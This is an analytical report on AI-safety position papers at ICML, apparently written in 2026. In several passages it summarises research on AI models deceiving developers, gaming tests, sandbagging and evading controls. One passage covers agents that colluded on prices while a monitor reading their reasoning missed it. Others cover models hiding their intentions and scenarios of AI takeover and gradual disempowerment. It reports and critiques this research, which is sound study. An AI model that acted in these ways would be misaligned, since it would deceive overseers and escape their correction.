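The demand for version histories also came late. The call told authors to describe their use of AI but did not tell them to save their drafts, so anyone who wrote in a program that keeps no history learned of the requirement when they could no longer meet it. NeurIPS expects such records to become standard. If they do, future calls should tell authors about the requirement before they start writing.

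### Judging arguments that cost almost nothing to write

Until recently, a well-written eight-page argument was decent evidence that somebody had thought about the subject for a few weeks. The argument could still be wrong, but the effort of writing it limited how many bad papers reviewers had to read. AI has mostly removed that limit, and the track was already short of reviewers before submissions jumped in 2026.

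Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it. If reviewers could quickly tell a good argument from a polished bad one, the track wouldn't need a rule about authorship. Munger's title proposes the obvious alternative, that editors reject bad AI-written papers because they are bad. The position track's chairs tried something similar in 2025 with papers they couldn't follow, and conceded that their criteria were subjective. A detector applies the same test to every paper and takes minutes, but it estimates whether AI wrote the paper, which matters less than whether the argument is sound.

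In the statistics blog post *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica (2026) works out when it makes sense to reject papers because a detector flags them as AI-written. Some authors let AI do both the thinking and the writing, while others have their own ideas and let AI write them up. An accurate detector flags both groups and almost nobody else. If p is the share of all authors who outsource both and q is the share who outsource only the writing, the chance that a flagged paper comes from the first group is p/(p + q). A conference should reject flagged papers if this chance is greater than c/(c + 1), where c is how many times worse it is to reject an acceptable paper than to accept an unacceptable one.

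With p at 40%, q at 20% and c at 2, both sides equal two thirds, so the decision could go either way. If q rises to 25% because fewer authors write for themselves, the chance falls below that, to 62%, and the conference shouldn't reject on the flag alone. Jessica made up these percentages, and nobody seems to know the real ones.

The chairs would reject this framing, since both groups break their rule. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a conference should punish someone who has a good idea but submits an AI-generated paper. The case for punishment depends on reviewers being unable to tell the two groups apart, and it would weaken if chairs could easily find out which authors understand their own papers.

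One way to check is to question the authors. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, picked ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, authors turned up for seven of the papers. Shah asked them about things like their notation and claimed results, and for three of the papers they couldn't answer basic questions. He rejected all ten submissions.

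Shah and colleagues have also built an automated version, *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model writes eight questions about a paper and grades the answers. They tested it on 31 researchers, who had 15 minutes for one of their own papers and 15 for somebody else's. A randomly chosen own-paper score was higher than a randomly chosen score on somebody else's paper about 90% of the time. This is promising but too unreliable to be the only reason for rejecting anyone, and Payan and colleagues say that a poor result alone shouldn't count as proof of a violation.

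Such questions might suit position papers particularly well. In a call about a paper on outside testing of AI models, the chairs could ask whether its argument would still hold if companies' own staff found the same dangers. A twenty-minute call about each of the 123 doubtful papers would have taken 41 hours, or about a day each for three chairs and two assistants. Some authors could pass by carefully studying an argument that a model had written for them. They might not deserve credit for the idea, but they would have done the checking that the chairs didn't want to leave to reviewers.

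## Which AI safety arguments the tracks have published

ICML doesn't say which of its position papers are about AI safety, so the counts in this section are this report's own. They cover the position papers ICML accepted in 2025 and 2026, but not those from ICML 2024 or NeurIPS.

A paper counts as a safety paper if the main argument in its title or abstract is about at least one of these:

- how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, or keep them under human control
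- how to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, or serious deliberate misuse of it
- what AI safety research and regulation should cover, or how people should do it
- whether researchers should be trying to build AGI at all

Papers on fairness, privacy, reliability or computer security don't count unless they tie their main argument to one of these questions. Papers about how to reach AGI don't count either. Edward Chang's, for example, argues that language models can reach it with an added layer that coordinates them.

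A search for "safety" and "alignment" would be quicker but less accurate. In the 2026 titles, it would wrongly include a paper on "aesthetic alignment", about image generators that make everything pretty, and miss "Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers".

| | ICML 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers accepted | 73 | 215 |
| Safety papers | 8 (11%) | 27 (13%) |
| Safety papers plus borderline cases | 15 (21%) | About 37 (17%) |

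The 2025 figures come from dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a bibliography page that gives titles but no abstracts. The 2026 figures come from ICML's own list, which includes abstracts. The 2025 count may therefore miss papers that mention safety only in the abstract, so the rise from 11% to 13% means little. The rise in numbers is real, though, because ICML accepted almost three times as many position papers in 2026 as in 2025, while the number of main-track papers only doubled.

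Most of the borderline papers are about security, oversight or regulation in general. One from 2025 argues that AI agents need a secure way to prove whom they are acting for. Another reader could reasonably classify several papers differently. For example, Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas co-wrote a 2025 paper on how humanity might gradually lose its influence to AI, which counts as a safety argument. They also co-wrote a 2026 paper urging researchers to test teams of people and AI instead of AI alone, because the usual tests steer developers towards replacing people. The 2026 paper doesn't count because its abstract never mentions safety or control, but the same worry probably motivated both.

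Sorting the 35 safety papers by their main argument gives five groups of similar size.

| Main argument | ICML 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual claims about alignment or AGI | 1 | 3 |
| Forecasts and warnings of serious harm | 2 | 4 |
| Proposals for research, training and evaluation | 1 | 8 |
| Proposals for law or company policy | 2 | 6 |
| Criticism of safety research | 2 | 6 |

### Concepts and warnings

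The conceptual group is the smallest. In its only 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call on the field to "stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research". One of the 2026 papers argues that different meanings of "alignment" lead to competing technical priorities.

Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin argue that safety work on self-improving agents should test whether people will still be able to teach them in the future. They say current safety work mostly tests whether a system behaves well now. An agent that rewrites itself to perform better may damage its own ability to learn, and people could then no longer correct it, even if it had never tried to resist them. They propose that developers enforce a minimum level of learnability.

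Rakshit Trivedi and colleagues argue that a "solipsistic superintelligence" is unlikely to be cooperative. They use the term for an extremely capable system trained as if the world would not react to it. But people and other AI systems would adapt to what it did, so the more it exploited patterns in past data, the sooner those patterns would stop holding. They argue that cooperation depends on how everyone responds to everyone else, and that developers can't simply add it to one system as a skill. This is a good reason to think such a system might not cooperate, but the title's claim that cooperation is "unlikely" is stronger and would need some account of how often systems trained this way end up in conflict.

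Most of the warnings are about harm that builds up slowly. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that even if every model behaved safely, AI could weaken a society's ability to govern itself, for instance by flooding government agencies with more submissions than they can read. Jaeho Kim and colleagues warn of "AI lock-in", in which people and countries lose skills by relying on AI and are helpless when it fails or somebody cuts off their access.

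Two other 2026 papers are closer to the traditional worry about losing control. Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues write about open-ended agents, which keep generating new behaviour indefinitely. They argue that developers must solve such an agent's safety problems before deploying it widely, because developers can't predict what it will become. Fengyu Duan and colleagues want developers to prepare for systems that deceive them by subverting training, gaming tests or evading controls. They argue that deception deserves priority because a deceived developer can't reliably find any of the other risks. This is one of the better arguments on the list, because it gives a reason to rank one danger above others without estimating how likely each is.

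### Proposals for training, testing and regulation

Several papers in the research group are about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Bijean Ghafouri and colleagues point out that behavioural scientists have known for sixty years that people give opinions they don't hold, make up preferences on the spot and interpret the same question differently. Developers may therefore be training models on noise. Cristina Garbacea argues that models should learn each user's preferences instead of an average of everyone's. This is harder to do if many judgements are noise, because averaging removes some of it and a model that learns from one person has far fewer judgements to average.

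Jason Lucas and colleagues argue that safety training fails speakers of less common languages. They report that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese. The models that developers use to score answers during training are right only 49–50% of the time in these languages, no better than chance. They therefore argue for building safety in earlier, when the model first learns from text.

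Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues say that developers must teach AI agents to hack, because attackers can already strip the safeguards from openly available models and defenders need to find weaknesses before they do. They propose confining these agents to audited test environments and releasing them in stages. Their proposal is still in tension with the caution of Sheth and colleagues, since researchers would be building a dangerous capability on purpose.

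Among the policy papers, Shayne Longpre and more than thirty co-authors argued in 2025 that in-house evaluation of general-purpose AI is not enough, and called for third-party evaluation and a way to disclose flaws. Their paper is a real counterpart to the invented one on outside testing in earlier sections. In the same year, Serena Booth argued for strong consumer protection as a defence for AI safety in the United States.

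In 2026, Arthur Goemans and colleagues argued that rules focused on the model will work less well as more capability comes from outside it. A company can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power for each answer, better tools or access to restricted resources. Tests before release may miss these gains. Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez proposed studying a tax on the use of AI models to protect government revenue as AI replaces workers.

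Matthew Riemer and colleagues want AI agents to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. In their experiments, agents running on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market and tended to collude, even when told not to. A second model that read the agents' written reasoning could not tell when the researchers had steered them towards collusion. Regulators looking for evidence of a conspiracy would therefore find none, so Riemer and colleagues propose judging agents by what they do. Going from one model in one simulated market to a rule for all such agents is a large step, but the experiment does support the claim that reading the reasoning isn't enough.

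### Criticism of safety research

Eight of the 35 papers mainly criticise safety research, some for neglecting important harms. According to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025), "AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work", by Sanchaita Hazra and colleagues, accepts that harmful content, manipulation and existential risks are pressing, but calls a focus on them too narrow. It argues for more attention to the effects of AI on jobs and inequality, and recommends supporting workers and using collective licences to pay people whose work trains AI.

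Neil Kale and colleagues argue that protecting children requires new safety methods. Researchers normally test a safeguard by collecting examples of harmful content and trying to make a model produce more, which is illegal and unethical when the content is child sexual abuse material. The paper lists 15 open problems that result from these restrictions.

Other papers criticise the field's methods or outlook. Ming Jin and Hyunin Lee argued in 2025 that AI safety must adopt an "antifragile" perspective, a term for things that get stronger under stress instead of just surviving it. Tim Beyer and colleagues found that tests of language model safety have so many sources of error, including small datasets and unreliable automated judges, that researchers sometimes can't fairly compare an attack with a defence.

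Vansh Gupta and colleagues make a similar complaint about research on models that seem to deceive or flatter people. They say its concepts are often ambiguous and its experiments too weak to show what causes the behaviour, and they propose levels of evidence that studies should meet before anyone uses them to decide on releases or regulation. ICML published this paper alongside the one by Duan and colleagues on preparing for deception. The two positions are compatible, because it may be sensible to prepare for a danger before the evidence for it is strong, but they recommend different work for a researcher who has one year.

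### Orals and awards

In 2025, ICML chose 12 of its 73 position papers for talks and another 12 as spotlight posters, about a third in total. Of the eight safety papers, the one by Hazra and colleagues got a talk and the one by Longpre and colleagues got a spotlight. A quarter of the safety papers were therefore selected, a lower share than for the whole track, but one more spotlight would have made it higher. If the borderline papers count too, the share is a third, the same as for the whole track.

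This count doesn't include the 2026 talks, but the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) lists one for a paper on how alignment methods could help censors. ICML also gave a spotlight to Ghafouri and colleagues' paper on human preferences.

Safety papers have done much better in the awards. Hazra and colleagues won one of the two outstanding position paper awards in 2025, and a paper on peer review won the other. In 2026 the censorship paper won the only award, and the only honourable mention went to Li Qiwei and colleagues for a paper on sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown. They argue that deepfake research concentrates on detecting fakes so that viewers aren't fooled, which does little for the victims because knowing that an image is fake doesn't undo the harm to them.

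Three of the four papers honoured in those two years count as safety papers. If ICML had picked the four at random, the chance of picking at least three safety papers would have been below 1%. But this result depends on counting the deepfake paper as a safety paper, and four papers are too few to show a lasting preference.

All three papers criticise researchers for overlooking a harm, which suits the way the awards are judged. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, explain that area chairs nominated papers and that the track's two chairs, Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, then read all of them independently and ranked them almost identically. The chairs praised the two papers they chose for framing "important but neglected issues" and for their evidence, treatment of opposing views and practical proposals. A paper about a harm that researchers have overlooked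 can more easily show that its issue is neglected, and it can address its call to action to the researchers at the conference.

The chairs' agreement is encouraging, given how often reviewers disagree. But the awards reflect two people's judgement, whereas an 11-member committee chose the main track's winners.

### Arguments that are rare or missing

The best-known argument for catastrophic risk is that a highly capable AI system with the wrong goal would seek power and resist correction, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. Judging by the titles on the 2025 list and the abstracts on the 2026 list, no paper makes this its main argument. The papers by Duan and colleagues on deception and by Trivedi and colleagues on superintelligence come closest.

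No paper on either list appears to call for a halt to training more powerful models, though Sheth and colleagues ask for safety before deployment and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject AGI as a goal. No paper is mainly about AI helping people make biological weapons, although Hazra and colleagues name biosecurity as one of the field's current priorities. None forecasts when AGI will arrive, and the closest is a paper disputing that AI capabilities are growing exponentially.

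The opposite view is missing too. No paper seems to argue outright that fears of an AI catastrophe are unfounded.

This count excludes papers on whether AI systems could have welfare. The 2026 list is one-sided on that question, with no paper arguing for protecting AI systems for their own sake. Yunze Xiao and colleagues argue that no independent test could show a measure of AI welfare to be wrong, so companies shouldn't use such measures to decide on releases or to resist audits. Erik Bekkers and Anna Ciaunica argue that only living things are conscious, and that unplugging a machine that begs for its life is therefore the rational choice.

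These gaps may have several causes. People who made the classic arguments in books and essays may see no need to submit them to a conference. ICML also asks for positions that evidence can count against and for steps that readers can take, which a paper on flawed tests can offer more easily than one on a future superintelligence. Researchers who can test part of a concern experimentally may prefer the main track, which in 2026 gave an honourable mention to a study by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues of what happens when developers train models against lie detectors. Agarwal and colleagues praised the study for combining experiments with proofs. Reviewers may also be rejecting position papers that make the missing arguments.

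### Why the lists can't show bias

A list of accepted papers can't show whether reviewers are biased for or against safety papers, because most rejected papers aren't public. If ICML accepted position papers in 2026 at the main track's rate of 26.6%, it received about 810 of them. If 100 of those were safety papers, the 27 accepted safety papers would match the general rate almost exactly. If 200 were, reviewers accepted safety papers less than half as often as other papers, and if only 50 were, more than twice as often.

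ICML stopped naming the AI safety community in its suggested topics after 2024. Both lists come from later years, so they also can't show whether this change had any effect.

Even the number of safety submissions wouldn't settle the question, because the rejected papers might have been worse. Researchers would need to read them, or send reviewers pairs of papers that argue equally well for opposite conclusions. But ICML could easily publish how many position papers it receives and accepts on each topic without naming rejected authors, which would at least show whether acceptance rates differ between topics.

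## Three safety position papers examined

The three papers all appeared in ICML's position track, but they make different kinds of argument. Jan Kulveit and colleagues forecast how humanity could lose control of its own institutions. Tushita Jha, Rory Svarc and Mateusz Bagiński analyse what researchers mean by "alignment". Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann warn that censors could also use the methods researchers use to make AI systems safe. None of the papers bases its main claim on its own experiments.

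### A forecast of gradual disempowerment

Most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden event, such as a system that deceives its developers and then seizes power. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any such event, even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a longer version of the argument, which runs roughly like this:

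1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people's wishes fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work.
3. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, and those who refuse to use it will lose out to those who do.
4. As institutions stop needing people, both kinds of influence will weaken.
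5. A loss of influence in one area will cause losses in the others, because money buys political power and political power affects who gets money.
6. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to shape their future, and might even struggle to feed themselves.

The most original idea here is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government funded by income tax has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to care whether citizens had a say. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, though political scientists disagree about how far oil makes governments less accountable.

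Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that the modern economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. The figures support that description of the present, but the labour share could also count against the forecast, since it stayed steady through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. The forecast therefore depends heavily on AI being different from earlier machines. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complex ones, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work.

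They also explain why companies would replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than its rivals. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions apply to employees but not to software. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, even before AI can do the work, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

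The argument covers two outcomes, one much more severe than the other. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder outcome as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares mainly about living standards could reject this value premise.

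They answer two obvious objections. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off, and they reply that it did so while economies still needed workers. The second is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI could make it harder for people to organise. The second reply explains why resistance would be difficult but doesn't show that it would fail.

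### What changed for the conference

The second revision of the longer version is dated 29 January 2025, a day before ICML's deadline for position papers, so the group probably worked on both versions at once.

The most visible change is the title. The longer version's subtitle, "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", names a subject, which ICML's rules don't allow. The conference title instead makes a claim that somebody could deny. It also sounds more certain than the abstract, which says that the process "could lead to" an irreversible loss of influence. The title and abstract are consistent, since a risk is something that could happen, but the title leaves out the events that would have to happen first.

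The abstract barely changed. It still opens with "This paper examines" instead of ICML's suggested "This position paper argues that", and the thesis comes near the end. In the longer version, AI may pursue bad outcomes more aggressively "to the extent that" institutions already reward them, but the conference abstract drops this qualification and warns only that AI may amplify existing misalignments.

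In another sentence, "human interests" became "human preferences". This fits the longer version's definition of alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. But AI could change what people want, as the paper's own discussion of culture implies. If it persuaded everyone to be content with having no influence, institutions would satisfy their preferences perfectly and so count as perfectly aligned under this definition. "Interests" was the better word, because being powerless can be bad for people who don't mind it.

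Length probably forced bigger changes. The conference version takes up 11 pages of the proceedings. In the longer version, the discussion of the economy is still going on page five, and culture, governments, the links between them and possible remedies come after it. The longer version also answers objections as they arise and has no alternative views section. ICML required one in 2025, so the conference version had to add it while shortening the rest.

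The lay summary on ICML's page for the paper is almost identical to the longer version's executive summary. It includes the admission that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. The paper does suggest ways to slow it, and research on measuring how much influence people still have. But a paper with this admission might have been less likely to be accepted in 2026, when ICML made plausible steps towards a solution one of its review criteria.

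### Who would own the AI?

The most detailed objection comes from *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes that a critic posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. The critic accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they will still own capital, such as companies, land and computers.

Suppose workers get 60% of a country's income and the owners of capital get 40%. If AI does all the work and earns nothing for itself, the owners get 100%. As long as the owners are people, people still receive all the income, and only its distribution among them changes. The critic adds that if AI systems did earn wages, competition from new AI systems might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

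On this view, the likely result is a small, extremely powerful elite. The critic finds it hard to see how that elite would lose control too. Its members might be a few dozen politicians and executives with good reasons to cooperate, each with honest AI advisers to warn them of the danger. The critic guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite reliably aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

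Kulveit and colleagues already consider people living on capital or a basic income. They argue that owning wealth is different from directing it. Someone with a pension fund owns a small share of hundreds of companies but controls none of them. If AI systems make most decisions about investment and production, too quickly for anyone to check, human owners could end up in the same position.

The critic responds that delegating to a reliable agent isn't a loss of control. An owner can still compete by letting AI systems invest for her without supervision, as long as they act in her interests. The dispute depends on how well aligned the systems are. The elite should be safe if the systems are well aligned, and if they are badly misaligned, the danger is the familiar one of AI seizing power. The forecast adds the most for systems in between, which don't seek power but flatter their users, cut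 corners and play down problems.

The critic then builds the strongest version of that middle case and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, around twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers like AI that flatters them and don't want to hear from it that humanity is losing control. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer businesses and own less each year. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, including the belief that it is fine for AI to use resources for its own purposes. The critic still doubts that moderate misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems would work on the problem for years and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

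The critic also suggests waiting to address gradual disempowerment until it starts to appear, because people will understand it better then. This advice is weaker, because if Kulveit and colleagues are right that each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist, people will be less able to act on that understanding by the time they have it.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a good argument that most people could lose their influence, but a much less complete one that all of humanity would, and this second claim is the weakest step in the forecast. Some commentators accept it more readily. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, for instance, treats the process as the baseline scenario even if developers solve alignment, and says people are unlikely to survive it for long.

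A different objection is that disempowerment might be good. A reader commented on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, the copy of that article on the forum LessWrong, that it would be acceptable if a better and smarter system took over. The Alignment Forum critic similarly thinks that aligned AI could make better decisions than selfish and incompetent humans. This disagreement is about whether people's control over their future is valuable in itself, so a more accurate forecast wouldn't settle it.

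In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that every feedback loop in the forecast's account of society makes disempowerment worse. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise organise against it long before that happens.

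The complaint is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, though mainly to explain why it would be difficult. Jedlička is right that they don't explain when it might succeed. His alternative isn't necessarily safer, though. His main historical example is the development of weapons, where the success of the atomic bomb project encouraged governments and companies to spend more on military research. Fear of AI could have the same effect on rival states. He claims only that more futures are possible than the forecast allows, which is a good reason to be less confident in any one of them.

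### Three things "alignment" can mean

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole economies as well as to AI systems. Researchers who apply it only to AI also mean different things by it. In *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), Jha, Svarc and Bagiński distinguish three meanings by asking what each group is trying to align, and with what.

| Meaning | What researchers try to align | With what | Example of a failure |
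|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour they can measure | What the developers intend | A model describes a picture wrongly |
| Social judiciousness | A system in use, with its social setting | An outside moral standard | A recommender system gets the clicks its designers wanted and polarises its users |
| Takeover avoidance | What a future, highly capable system optimises for | Aims that don't lead it to take over | A system hides its real aim until nobody can stop it |

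According to the paper, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on AI takeover, and other researchers later gave it wider meanings. Many people now encounter it in connection with chatbots, where it often means that the model is helpful and inoffensive, which is a kind of task reliability.

The formal definition of takeover avoidance is too broad. Under it, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", which doesn't mention takeover. A recommender system that a company deliberately trained to addict people would fit this definition, although it belongs in the row about social judiciousness. The surrounding discussion makes the intended meaning clear, so the distinction still holds, but the broad wording is awkward in a paper whose main request is that people define the word carefully.

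The argument needs only two premises. The first, which the paper's many quotations establish, is that researchers use "alignment" for all three aims. The second is that work towards one aim can set back another. If both are true, two researchers could undo each other's work while each saying they were improving alignment.

### When a more truthful model is more dangerous

Jha and colleagues use hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts, to illustrate the conflict. Someone concerned with social judiciousness would want to reduce hallucination because it spreads misinformation.

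Suppose a model has an aim its developers don't know about. To pursue it without being caught, the model needs accurate beliefs about its situation, such as whether somebody is testing it and what its monitors can see. If the training that stops it from making up facts also makes these beliefs more accurate, the model can deceive its developers more effectively. It could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test so that they underestimate it. People concerned about AI takeover might therefore oppose this training unless it came with safeguards.

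The argument relies on the doubtful assumption that reducing hallucination improves a model's understanding of its situation. Whether it does probably depends on the method. Training a model to say "I don't know" more often might not teach it anything new about its developers, whereas giving it better access to facts could. Jha and colleagues list the size of this effect as a question for future research, so their main example of a conflict is still a hypothesis.

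The paper mentions a better example only briefly, the one on which the invented position paper in an earlier section was based. Training a model to make its written reasoning look safe is a success for task reliability, but OpenAI researchers warned in a 2025 study, which the paper cites, that it can lead the model to hide its intentions. This should have been the main example because researchers have already encountered the conflict it shows.

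The paper also distinguishes "positive" alignment, which means having the properties developers want, from "negative" alignment, which means lacking those they don't want. A footnote puts this into logic. Let W(a) mean that the developers want the system to do a, and D(a) that it does a. The footnote writes the two kinds as follows, for every act a:

- Positive: if D(a), then W(a).
- Negative: if not W(a), then not D(a).

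These are logically equivalent, so the paper attributes the difference to how people evaluate systems. It is easier to check that a model does one task well than that it has none of the countless possible faults. For example, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models made up facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5.

But the footnote seems to have positive alignment backwards. "The system does what we want" more naturally means that if W(a), then D(a), which is not equivalent to the negative version. A chatbot that refuses every request does nothing its developers object to, but also nothing they want. One that obeys every request, including requests for help with crimes, does everything they want, but also many things they don't. With this correction, the distinction no longer depends on how people run their tests, so the authors' case is stronger than they realised.

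### Do competing priorities mean incompatible aims?

In the paper's alternative views section, Jha and colleagues answer three objections. One is that a single idea of alignment could cover all three aims. They reply that no single ideal can unite the aims if some intervention helps one and harms another, just as nothing can be "red all over" and "green all over" at once.

This reply is the weakest part of the paper, because conflicts between methods don't show that the aims are incompatible. A drug can help the heart and damage the liver, but a healthy person has both a good heart and a good liver, and "health" covers both. Similarly, an AI system could be reliable, good for society and uninterested in taking over. However, the title claims only that the priorities compete, and a conflict between methods is enough to show that.

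They also say that since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who prefer other aims must find a takeover implausible. But a researcher could think a takeover quite likely and still work on bias, because she knows how to reduce bias but not how to prevent a takeover.

A more modest objection is that the aims usually support each other. Jha and colleagues agree that some work, such as filtering harmful text out of training data or having outsiders evaluate models, serves several aims. But they say outside evaluators might test whether a model can copy itself when the real concern was demographic bias, or the reverse. That would waste effort, but testing for one danger doesn't make the other worse. They add that anyone who believes the aims broadly agree should argue for that. The same applies to anyone who believes conflicts are common, and a few examples can't show how common they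 are.

The last objection is that the paper has no data. Jha and colleagues have a good reply, which is that researchers have to distinguish the aims before they can measure conflicts between them. They mention a 2025 study that found AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cite their own group. Citations can show that two communities exist, but not whether one community's work harms the other's goals.

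Some of this paper's recommendations amount to asking people to use a word more carefully, the kind of call to action an earlier section suggested a conceptual paper might make. Others go further, such as the advice to policymakers on which kind of alignment an audit should test. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment "with human intent", so auditors have to guess which kind it means.

The paper also recommends that large conferences create separate submission areas and reviewer pools for the different meanings of alignment. Reviewers would know the relevant debate better, but the two communities already ignore each other's papers and would have even less reason to read them. Assigning each position paper at least one reviewer from each community might work better.

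### How a censor could use alignment methods

In *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers are used to thinking of alignment as good, so they overlook that a system can achieve task reliability but fail at social judiciousness. For example, a government that trains a chatbot to praise its leader has achieved task reliability, because the chatbot does what its developers intended, but has failed badly at social judiciousness.

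Their paper claims that people can use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation, and that they already do. These two claims need different evidence. The abstract emphasises the first, with the phrase "may easily be misused". Ball and Hackemann put more weight on the second in their conference slides (2026), which include the line "It is already happening".

The argument that alignment methods can be misused is simple and convincing. These methods make a model follow the values chosen by whoever controls its training, whether or not those values are good. Governments and companies sometimes have reasons to hide or distort information. Those that control a model can train it to avoid discussing a massacre in the same way that other developers train theirs to avoid giving bomb-making instructions.

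Ball and Hackemann also have to define misuse, since all alignment suppresses or changes some answers. They count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. The second criterion is so broad that it could cover a chatbot that quietly recommends its maker's products, which is objectionable but much less serious than political censorship.

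The paper then goes through the three stages at which developers control what a model says.

| Stage | What a censor could do | Difficulty and effect | Reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training text | Remove an event or a viewpoint | Very expensive; changes what the model knows | Chinese companies filter out text using lists of forbidden keywords |
| Training on preferences or rules | Reward approved answers and refusals | Moderate to high cost; lasting, but others can undo it | China's internet regulator reportedly requires sets of questions that models must refuse |
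| Controlling the finished system | Add hidden instructions or block answers | Cheap and quick; superficial | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

Censors therefore face a trade-off between speed and thoroughness. A company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions (its system prompt) in minutes, but the model still contains the censored information, and a clever user may get it out. Removing the information altogether requires filtering enormous amounts of text and retraining the model.

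### Are governments and companies already doing it?

The evidence is strongest for China, where official rules, press reports and technical audits all support the claim. Since August 2023, China's rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that the regulator wants companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe. Companies also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Several research teams have separately found censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek.

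The cases are less informative about how the censorship works. A list of forbidden questions shows what a model must refuse, but not how its developers trained it to refuse. *Financial Times* journalists saw Yi-large withdraw its answer, and Ball and Hackemann infer that a filter was responsible. Their inference is probably right, since a model that had learned to refuse wouldn't normally write out the answer first.

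The paper's main example involving a company is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of edits to its system prompt. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler, which suggests that this kind of control is crude. But the paper also states that Grok was "purposely realigned" to promote claims of a white genocide in South Africa, and the headline of one article it cites for this attributes the episode to an employee's change. Musk may have wanted the change, but the headline doesn't support that, and the paper should have mentioned the other explanation.

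Another case doesn't fit the claim at all. Western models censor themselves to some extent when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the available text in that language comes largely from a censored internet. Ball and Hackemann (2026) present this on their project page as an example of how misuse of alignment methods can spread from one developer to another. But the government censored websites, which didn't require an alignment method. The case is worrying for a different reason, which is that old-fashioned censorship can affect new AI systems.

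The public versions also exaggerate a statistic. According to the paper, 34% of people in a six-country survey used generative AI every week in 2025, and looking for information was the most common use. The slides and the project page report this as 34% relying on AI for information weekly. The true figure must be lower unless every weekly user looked for information.

### Who is building the toolkit?

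The title also claims that the alignment community is building the censor's tools. This is true only if alignment research makes censorship easier or more effective than it would otherwise be. Showing this is harder than showing that misuse is possible or that it occurs.

Many reported cases involve simple tools. Keyword lists and blocked answers are much older than chatbots, and Ball and Hackemann themselves note that Google once censored its search results to enter the Chinese market. Training a model on human preferences is a better example, since alignment researchers did much to develop it. The paper could have looked for evidence that censors moved from keyword lists to these newer methods and that their censorship became harder to notice or avoid.

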